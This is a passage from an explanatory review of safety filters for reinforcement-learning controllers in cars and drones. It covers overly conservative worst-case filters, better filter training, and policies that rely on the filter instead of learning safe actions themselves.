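Neural networks can estimate the value for larger problems, and the vehicle studies and most recent filters avoid the grid. But an estimate can be wrong, as the violations with Oh and colleagues' network show. Simulating an emergency stop before each action is a good remedy where stopping is safe and the simulation is accurate. It is less useful for a drone that can't stop in midair, or for a car on a motorway with traffic behind it.

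### Filters that are too cautious

Planning for the worst disturbance can make a filter block actions that would almost always be safe. In the standard mathematics, the disturbance can react to the controller's choice as it is made. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that giving the disturbance this advantage leads to a conservative notion of safety. If the designer allows for a pedestrian who might step into the road at any moment, there may be no normal driving speed at which the car is certain to be safe.

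She can allow for only smaller disturbances, but then the guarantee won't cover larger ones. Choosing that limit means deciding how much risk to accept, much like choosing a collision penalty, but a limit on gusts or braking force is easier to check against measurements.

Some of the caution comes from errors in a learned filter, and better training can reduce it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts the filter's training episodes near states where the filter could still have prevented a failure but didn't. It also trains the filter more on high-reward situations, because too much caution does the most damage there.

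### A policy that leaves safety to the filter

Suppose an agent is driving toward a wall, and a filter checks each action it proposes. If the agent proposes full throttle, the filter brakes instead. If the agent proposes the same braking, the car moves the same way and earns the same reward. The two proposals therefore have equal advantages, so training doesn't teach the agent to prefer braking. If somebody later switches the filter off, the car may accelerate into the wall.

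*FAITH* (2026) accepts this and puts no safety term in the task reward. The policy and the learned filter are deployed together, so the policy never has to be safe by itself. This is reasonable if the filter is as dependable as the brakes. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier studies, policies that took no account of their filter triggered it repeatedly, making the vehicle jerk back and forth. They prove that the best policy need not have this problem, but an imperfectly trained one still can.

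Sometimes the agent learns to rely less on the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent chose the path for a drifting car and a filter corrected it. The filter made large corrections in an early training episode, fewer in a later one and few near the end. The evidence is limited to these three example episodes, and the agent probably improved because smoother driving also earned more reward. An agent might not stop proposing dangerous actions if the filter's corrections didn't reduce its reward.

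Bista suggests making the policy learn from the filter, for instance by penalising the difference between the proposed and executed actions. The designer then has to choose another weight, but a bad choice does less harm than it would with a collision penalty. If the weight is too low, the filter still blocks unsafe actions, and the designer can see the problem from how often it does so.
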